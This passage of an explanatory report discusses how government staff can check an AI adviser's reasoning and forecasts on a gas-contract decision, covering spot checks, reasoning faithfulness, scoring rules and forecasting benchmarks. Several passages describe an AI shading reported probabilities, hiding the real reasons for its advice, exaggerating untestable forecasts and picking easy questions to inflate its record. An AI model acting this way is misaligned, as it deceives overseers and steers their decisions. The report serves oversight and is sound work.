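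Several small checks can still be more reliable than one big one. Zhang and colleagues give a worked example, with assumed error rates, of checking the product of two large tables of numbers. A person who recalculates the whole product may make a mistake, so the risk of accepting a wrong result is up to 6.2 per cent. Five small randomised checks reduce that limit to 3.3 per cent. The person can also pursue suspicions between random checks, as long as each round keeps a fixed chance of a random check. This prevents the AI from steering the whole review.

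All this depends on q being below 1, meaning that each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim. Obfuscated arguments reduce that chance or remove it. With one false step among 1,024, even a person who never makes a mistake needs 3,067 passes. The ten-event chain is worse. If staff approve each figure that looks reasonable, all ten will pass whether the right figure is 0.933 or 0.88. Here q is 1, so each pass multiplies the score by 1 and repeating the check never changes it.

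### Do strategic judgments divide into steps?

The sensitive-debate protocol assumes that everyone agrees beforehand on a rule that turns the subclaims into a conclusion. Examples are a majority vote among studies and the formula that compares the losses from signing with those from waiting. There is no agreed rule for turning stalled talks, a tariff law and an angry speech into a probability of escalation. Choosing that rule is a large part of the synthesis, so staff who accept the AI's rule have accepted much of what they wanted to check. Zhang and colleagues leave contested judgments out of their model because the model needs claims that are definitely true or false.

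A deeper obstacle, according to Barnes and Christiano, is that experts are justified in being 90 per cent confident far more often than they can write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check at every step. An expert may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks, or on intuition from many earlier cases. A diplomat who has sat through forty negotiations may be right that the current one will fail, yet be unable to explain why in a short argument that a layperson could check.

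Writing out the steps doesn't guarantee that anyone will reject a bad one. Even if the American analysts of 1962 had clearly set out every step of their reasoning on Cuba, most readers at the time would probably still have accepted the faulty inference about Khrushchev.

Some parts of a strategic judgment can be checked separately, especially if staff ask for an argument with more support than it needs instead of a chain. Suppose the AI bases its claim that escalation is likely on nine separate indicators, and the staff's own experts agree that any five would be enough. The AI says that eight of them hold. For the claim to fail, at least four of those eight must be false. If staff check four of the eight at random, the chance that all four hold even though the claim fails is at most 1 in 70. Staff learn much more from these four checks than they would from checking four steps of a chain,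 provided that the indicators don't all come from the same source.

Staff still have to fully check every assumption that is essential to the recommendation, such as the assumption that the seller will keep delivering during a dispute, because no amount of other support can replace it.

Staff can also ask the AI, in separate sessions, to break down the same estimate in two different ways. If a chain of events gives a 0.5 probability of escalation and a comparison with past disputes gives 0.25, the answer depends on how the AI divided the question. That is a good reason to distrust the 0.5, even if nobody finds the faulty step.

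### Are the steps shown the ones that produced the advice?

An AI's written reasoning may be convincing without describing how the AI reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it does describe this. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which models' step-by-step explanations left out factors that had biased their answers.

One way to measure faithfulness is to plant a hint. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. These figures may not hold for an AI that a government would use today, because both models are old and exam questions are very different from gas contracts.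 But staff could run a similar test on their own system by adding a line to the prompt saying that the prime minister has already promised an ally to sign, then checking whether the advice changes and whether the reasoning mentions the promise.

Unfaithful reasoning can be honest. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to argue for a belief differently from how they reached it, because the judge can't follow the intuitions and shortcuts they used. Similarly, mathematicians often guess a result long before they find a proof, and guessing first doesn't make the proof weaker.

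An argument can therefore be worth accepting even if it is not the AI's real reason, as long as the reader can check all of it. Suppose the seller cut the price so that signing cost 75 units. Waiting costs 80 even if supply holds, so signing would be cheaper whatever the chance of escalation. Once staff had confirmed the costs, the delivery terms and the lack of a better option, the prime minister could accept that argument from any adviser, including one that recommended signing only to please.

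At the real price of 100, the argument holds only if the probability of escalation is above 0.31, and the prime minister has only the AI's judgment that it is 0.5. That figure should get some weight if the AI based it on a careful comparison with past disputes, but none if it came from a hint in the prompt that the government wanted to sign, however reasonable the ten steps look. The AI's real reason for its recommendation also matters for the next brief, because a sound argument that it found after making up its mind is little evidence that its next recommendation will be right.

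## Do forecasts that resolve early show whether the final advice is sound?

An AI's predictions come true or false regardless of whether its written reasons are its real ones. The gas contract runs for ten years, but some of the AI's beliefs about the dispute will prove right or wrong within weeks. An *intermediate forecast* is a prediction that bears on the recommendation and resolves (comes true or false) before anyone knows the final outcome.

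### Turning the brief into dated questions

Nobody can score the statement that the dispute "may well escalate". One official might count an angry speech as escalation, while another waits for a closed pipeline. A usable question names an event, a deadline and the source that will settle it. Staff might define escalation as the seller recalling its ambassador or suspending the transit agreement, and go by the two governments' announcements. It is now December, so they could ask the AI these questions:

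| Question | AI's probability | What the answer bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Will the two governments announce a date for new talks by 15 January? | 0.5 | The chance of escalation |
| Will the dispute escalate by 31 March? | 0.2 | The chance of escalation |
| Will gas for next winter cost more on 1 February than today? | 0.6 | The cost of a cut |
| Will storage still be above 30 per cent on 1 March? | 0.95 | Very little |

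Staff should write the questions themselves. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that AI systems in the company's trials wrote questions that had ambiguous criteria or relied on data that does not exist. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in finding such faults.

### Scoring a probability

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

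The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For someone who believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected score is:

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The reported probability r affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals p. A rule that used the absolute difference instead of its square would encourage exaggeration. Someone who believes the probability is 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 but only 0.20 for reporting 1.

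This protection works only if the forecaster cares only about the score. An AI that believes the chance of escalation is 0.3 but reports 0.5 worsens its expected score by only 0.04. Its formula favours waiting at 0.3 and signing at 0.5, so an AI that wanted the contract signed would consider that a small loss.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it rates 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Resolution*, which here is unrelated to questions resolving, measures how well the forecaster separates cases with different chances. Suppose one in five disputes escalates. A forecaster that always gives 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling disputes apart, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16. Another forecaster gives 0.6 for a fifth of the disputes and 0.1 for the rest, and the two groups escalate at those rates. It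 is equally well calibrated but scores 0.12.

### What it costs to wait for an answer

An early result can change the recommendation. Suppose the AI puts the chance of escalation at 0.2 if the governments announce new talks by 15 January and 0.8 if they don't. The prime minister could delay the decision until then, and wait if talks are announced or sign if they aren't. Delaying the decision is worth 3.6 units on average, as in the sensitivity analysis.

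But putting off the contract is already a choice to wait, and supply might fail before 15 January. The seller will also see the news and could raise the price if the talks fail. If the increase were 8 units, the delay would cost 4 units on average, more than the answer is worth. The prime minister could instead offer to pay the seller to hold the price until 15 January, but on these figures should pay no more than 3.6 units.

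Waiting until March would be harder to justify. The AI gives escalation a 0.2 chance by then and a 0.5 chance within the year. If there is no escalation by March, the chance for the remaining months is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.375. That is still above the flip point of 0.31, so the prime minister would sign the contract anyway, having gone the winter without it.

### How many forecasts make a record

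The prime minister can also use the results to build a record of the adviser's accuracy. This needn't delay the decision, because the forecasts can be scored afterwards. A single result is very weak evidence, however. When a calibrated adviser rates events 80 per cent likely, 20 per cent of them don't happen. For an overconfident adviser the figure might be 35 per cent, which makes a single miss only 1.75 times as probable as it would be with the calibrated one.

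Telling those two advisers apart takes about 50 independent forecasts. The calibrated adviser should get about 40 right and the overconfident one 32 or 33. If staff distrust any adviser who gets 35 or fewer right, they will wrongly distrust a calibrated one about 6 per cent of the time and catch the overconfident one 81 per cent of the time. If the overconfident adviser were instead right 75 per cent of the time, a test with similar error rates would need about 420 forecasts.

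These forecasts all give a probability of 80 per cent. An AI makes forecasts across the whole probability scale, so staff need several times as many to test each level separately.

Rankings are just as noisy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that a forecaster noticeably less accurate than a perfect one would still beat the perfect one in 24 per cent of 50-question tournaments. Forecasts about related events are even weaker evidence. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that the company's forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.086 for 16 races, against 0.101 for a prediction market, where people bet on events. All 16 races depended partly on the same national mood. The figures also assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where votes were still being counted. A Republican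 win there would have moved each score by more than the gap between them.

A single misjudgment of the seller could make all five forecasts from one gas brief wrong, so staff would learn more from one forecast in each of five unrelated briefs.

A quicker way to build a record is to test the AI on past events it has not read about. Finnveden (2024) suggests in *Project ideas* sorting training text by date so that a model could practise forecasting as it learned. Forethought notes that capable models trained only on old data would allow tests of long-range forecasts. For example, a model trained only on data up to 2010 could predict how a ten-year contract signed that year turned out, and staff could score the answer immediately.

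Such tests are easy to spoil, because the AI may find the answer while searching for background. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoided general search engines because a site can update a page without changing the date it displays, so a page that appears to predate the outcome may still reveal it.

### How well AI systems forecast in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The usual human standard is the *superforecasters*, people the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified as unusually accurate. Tetlock is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that asks AI systems about future events and scores their answers as the outcomes become known.

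In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting platforms, which often call for judgment about one-off events.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports forecasting scores on an index where always answering 50 per cent earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8, while language models without special tuning score over 61. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to every event that happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to every event that didn't. Harford calls such a score a lot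 better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience.

The comparison depends on an adjustment for question difficulty, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though they normally do better in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

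Tests run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoid this problem because professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, and the AI systems can't see the professionals' answers. The tests score the AI systems against the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy and a negative score meaning the professionals did better. A team of the ten best AI systems scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The spring score was based on 99 shared questions, and its 95 per cent interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which includes zero. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer round, a gap far too small to show that either side was better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

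The prime minister should not assume that the gas adviser is this good. Most of the leading systems are specialised forecasters that use one or more language models in a long research process. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general-purpose models were about six months behind these forecasters in November.

Some systems may also owe part of their accuracy to other forecasters. When ForecastBench's organisers included market prices in the prompt, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with those prices, and it copied 26 of 122 exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entrants' forecasts with the prices they received. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none reliably beat those prices once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median did not either, so copying a good price is hard to improve on. But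 there may be no market on whether this seller will recall its ambassador, and an AI that earned its record by following prices would then have no price to use.

### Longer horizons and government forecasts

These records cover short periods. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved between January and May. ForecastBench includes questions up to ten years ahead, but Good Judgment points out that those resolved so far are mostly the shortest ones and those about data series. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* notes that accuracy falls as the date gets further away. In an earlier study, Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. An AI that correctly predicts the seller's behaviour until March has therefore given little evidence that it can predict the eighth year of the contract.

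Government analysts have a longer forecasting record than AI systems. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published scores for 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which suggested that intelligence analysts are usually right. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most for policy. They seldom gave probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, the range that contains the AI's 0.5 for escalation.

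Mandel and Barnes also showed how a record can improve later forecasts. When they adjusted the probabilities to correct for the analysts' usual underconfidence, most of the calibration error disappeared. Staff could do the same for an AI. If events it gives an 80 per cent chance have happened 65 per cent of the time over hundreds of forecasts, they can treat its next 80 per cent forecast as about 65 per cent.

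However, an average can hide a bias in the area that matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. An AI with a good overall record could likewise overstate the risks in energy disputes, and staff would see this only if they scored its forecasts on those disputes separately.

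### Finding early questions that matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's *conditional trees* are a way to find early questions that bear on a distant one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their estimates, counting only events with at least a 10 per cent chance of happening. Each event can lead to others, which form the tree's branches.

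The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would believe about extinction if the event happened and if it didn't. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would change their minds a lot.

Dai and colleagues use a standard formula for this kind of score:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

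VOI stands for value of information. p is the current probability of the distant event, q is the probability that the early question resolves "yes", and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the distant event after a "yes" and a "no". H measures uncertainty, from 0 when the answer is certain to 1 at even odds. The question about new talks scores 0.28 for the chance of escalation. A question about storage scores zero if its answer would leave the chance of escalation at 0.5.

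The March question scores 0.24, almost as much as the question about talks, even though neither answer would change the prime minister's decision. Staff therefore need to combine this score with the flip points from the sensitivity analysis.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 scored as more informative than any of the ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative. But the best one scored only 6.34 per cent of the maximum, so even a good early question may settle very little about an event decades away.

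These scores measure how far eight people expected to change their minds, and nobody can yet check whether such changes would bring them closer to the truth. The direction of a change can also be unclear. In the study, experts thought extinction more likely if an AI system first caused serious harm by taking over administrative decisions. One reader objected that such a warning might lead governments to act and reduce the risk. Avital Morris, a co-author, replied that in a related study, participants who were worried about AI expected a different kind of warning to lower the risk. Likewise, a brief interruption of gas in January could be the start of a larger cut, or it could push both governments to resume talks. Before learning the answer to a question, staff should write down which way each possible answer would shift their view.

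The method is labor-intensive, since it took more than 20 interviews. AI could do some of the work, but Dai and colleagues found that it was not yet good at choosing questions. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a large prediction market, and asked eight models to propose, for each one, an early question that would resolve within a given 30-day period. They then measured how far the original question's market price moved when the early question resolved. The strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, only narrowly beat a comparison based on random moments.

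Newer models may well do better, because scores closely tracked general ability. The measure also undervalues some good questions. If traders see an answer coming, the price moves before the question resolves, so they appear to have learned nothing from the final announcement.

### When the adviser picks its own questions

An AI that chooses which forecasts to offer can build an excellent record from questions like the one about storage. If it gives 0.95 to events that happen 95 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of about 0.05, but neither result shows whether it understands the dispute.

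Staff could compare the AI's score with that of a simple forecast on the same questions, such as a market price or the rate at which similar events have happened before. On questions about storage, someone who looked up past winters might also score 0.05, in which case the AI's score would not be evidence of skill. Staff should also require the AI to answer every question on their list, since it could otherwise get a better average by skipping the hard ones.

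Even a record on hard questions may concern the wrong part of the argument. The AI could correctly predict the date of the talks, the ambassador's recall and the price of gas, and still be wrong that escalation has a 0.8 probability of causing a cut. That forecast resolves only if the dispute escalates. It is uncertain whether skill at predicting diplomacy carries over to that forecast, and the same uncertainty limits what accurate facts can show about judgment.

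### Forecasts about the option not taken

The case for signing depends on what would happen if the government waited, but once the prime minister signs, nobody can score forecasts of what waiting would have led to. Prediction markets refund bets on such questions, which leaves no record of how accurate the forecasts were.

An AI that favours the contract can therefore overstate the danger of waiting, and if the prime minister follows its advice, no outcome will show that the forecast was wrong. The AI may also be less skilled at conditional questions. According to Alexander, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

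Even a conditional forecast that resolves may not show the prime minister what effect signing a gas contract would have. Suppose half of all gas disputes are dangerous and escalate 70 per cent of the time, while the rest are calm and escalate 10 per cent of the time. Signing a contract doesn't change either risk, but governments sign in 80 per cent of the dangerous disputes and 20 per cent of the calm ones. Disputes then escalate 58 per cent of the time after a government signs and 22 per cent of the time after it waits. Those figures would be accurate as forecasts, but a leader who read them as the effect of signing would wrongly conclude that it makes escalation more likely.

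Alexander describes a partial remedy, which is to ask for a separate forecast for each combination of circumstances that might influence both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, though no studies show how well it works. The method would also miss any circumstance that nobody thought to include.

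Randomising the decision solves both problems in principle. Yiling Chen, Ian Kash and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can reward honest conditional forecasts by giving every option some chance of selection and dividing the selected option's score by that chance. The prime minister could commit to signing with probability 0.95 and waiting with probability 0.05. A forecast about waiting would rarely resolve, but when it did, its score would be multiplied by 20, so exaggeration would no longer be safe. The choice would also not depend on how dangerous the dispute was.

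On the AI's figures, the 5 per cent chance of waiting would mean an average loss of only 0.6 units. But it would take about 1,000 such decisions to collect 50 resolved forecasts about waiting. A prime minister would also have to wait whenever the draw required it, and then explain to people in cold homes that a lottery had made the decision. If everyone expects the prime minister to ignore an awkward result, the incentive disappears.

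States can randomise smaller decisions they make often. An energy ministry with 300 towns waiting for insulation grants could choose at random which half to pay first, and score the AI's forecasts for both groups. That would test whether the AI can predict a policy's effects, though no hostile seller reacts to an insulation programme.

Researchers can also replay a decision in a game by loading a saved game, changing one decision and seeing what follows, as many times as they like. The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a free strategy game in which players build rival civilisations. Alexander suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal forecasts might be similar in the game and in the world. If so, the experiment would show how much to discount an AI's forecasts about waiting, but that similarity is untested.

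Consistency tests suit a government better, because they require neither a lottery nor a delay. Before any outcome is known, staff can ask for related probabilities in separate sessions and check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose the AI puts the chance that the government signs at 0.7, and the chance of escalation at 0.3 if it signs and 0.5 if it waits. The overall chance of escalation must be (0.7 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.5), or 0.36. If the AI gives 0.5 when staff ask for the overall chance directly, at least one of the four figures is wrong.

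Language models whose forecasts are consistent with each other tend to be more accurate, but the link is strong for some consistency tests and weak for others. Consistent figures can also all be wrong. If the AI changed its overall figure to 0.36, it would pass the test, but its 0.5 estimate for the chance of escalation after waiting would be no better supported.
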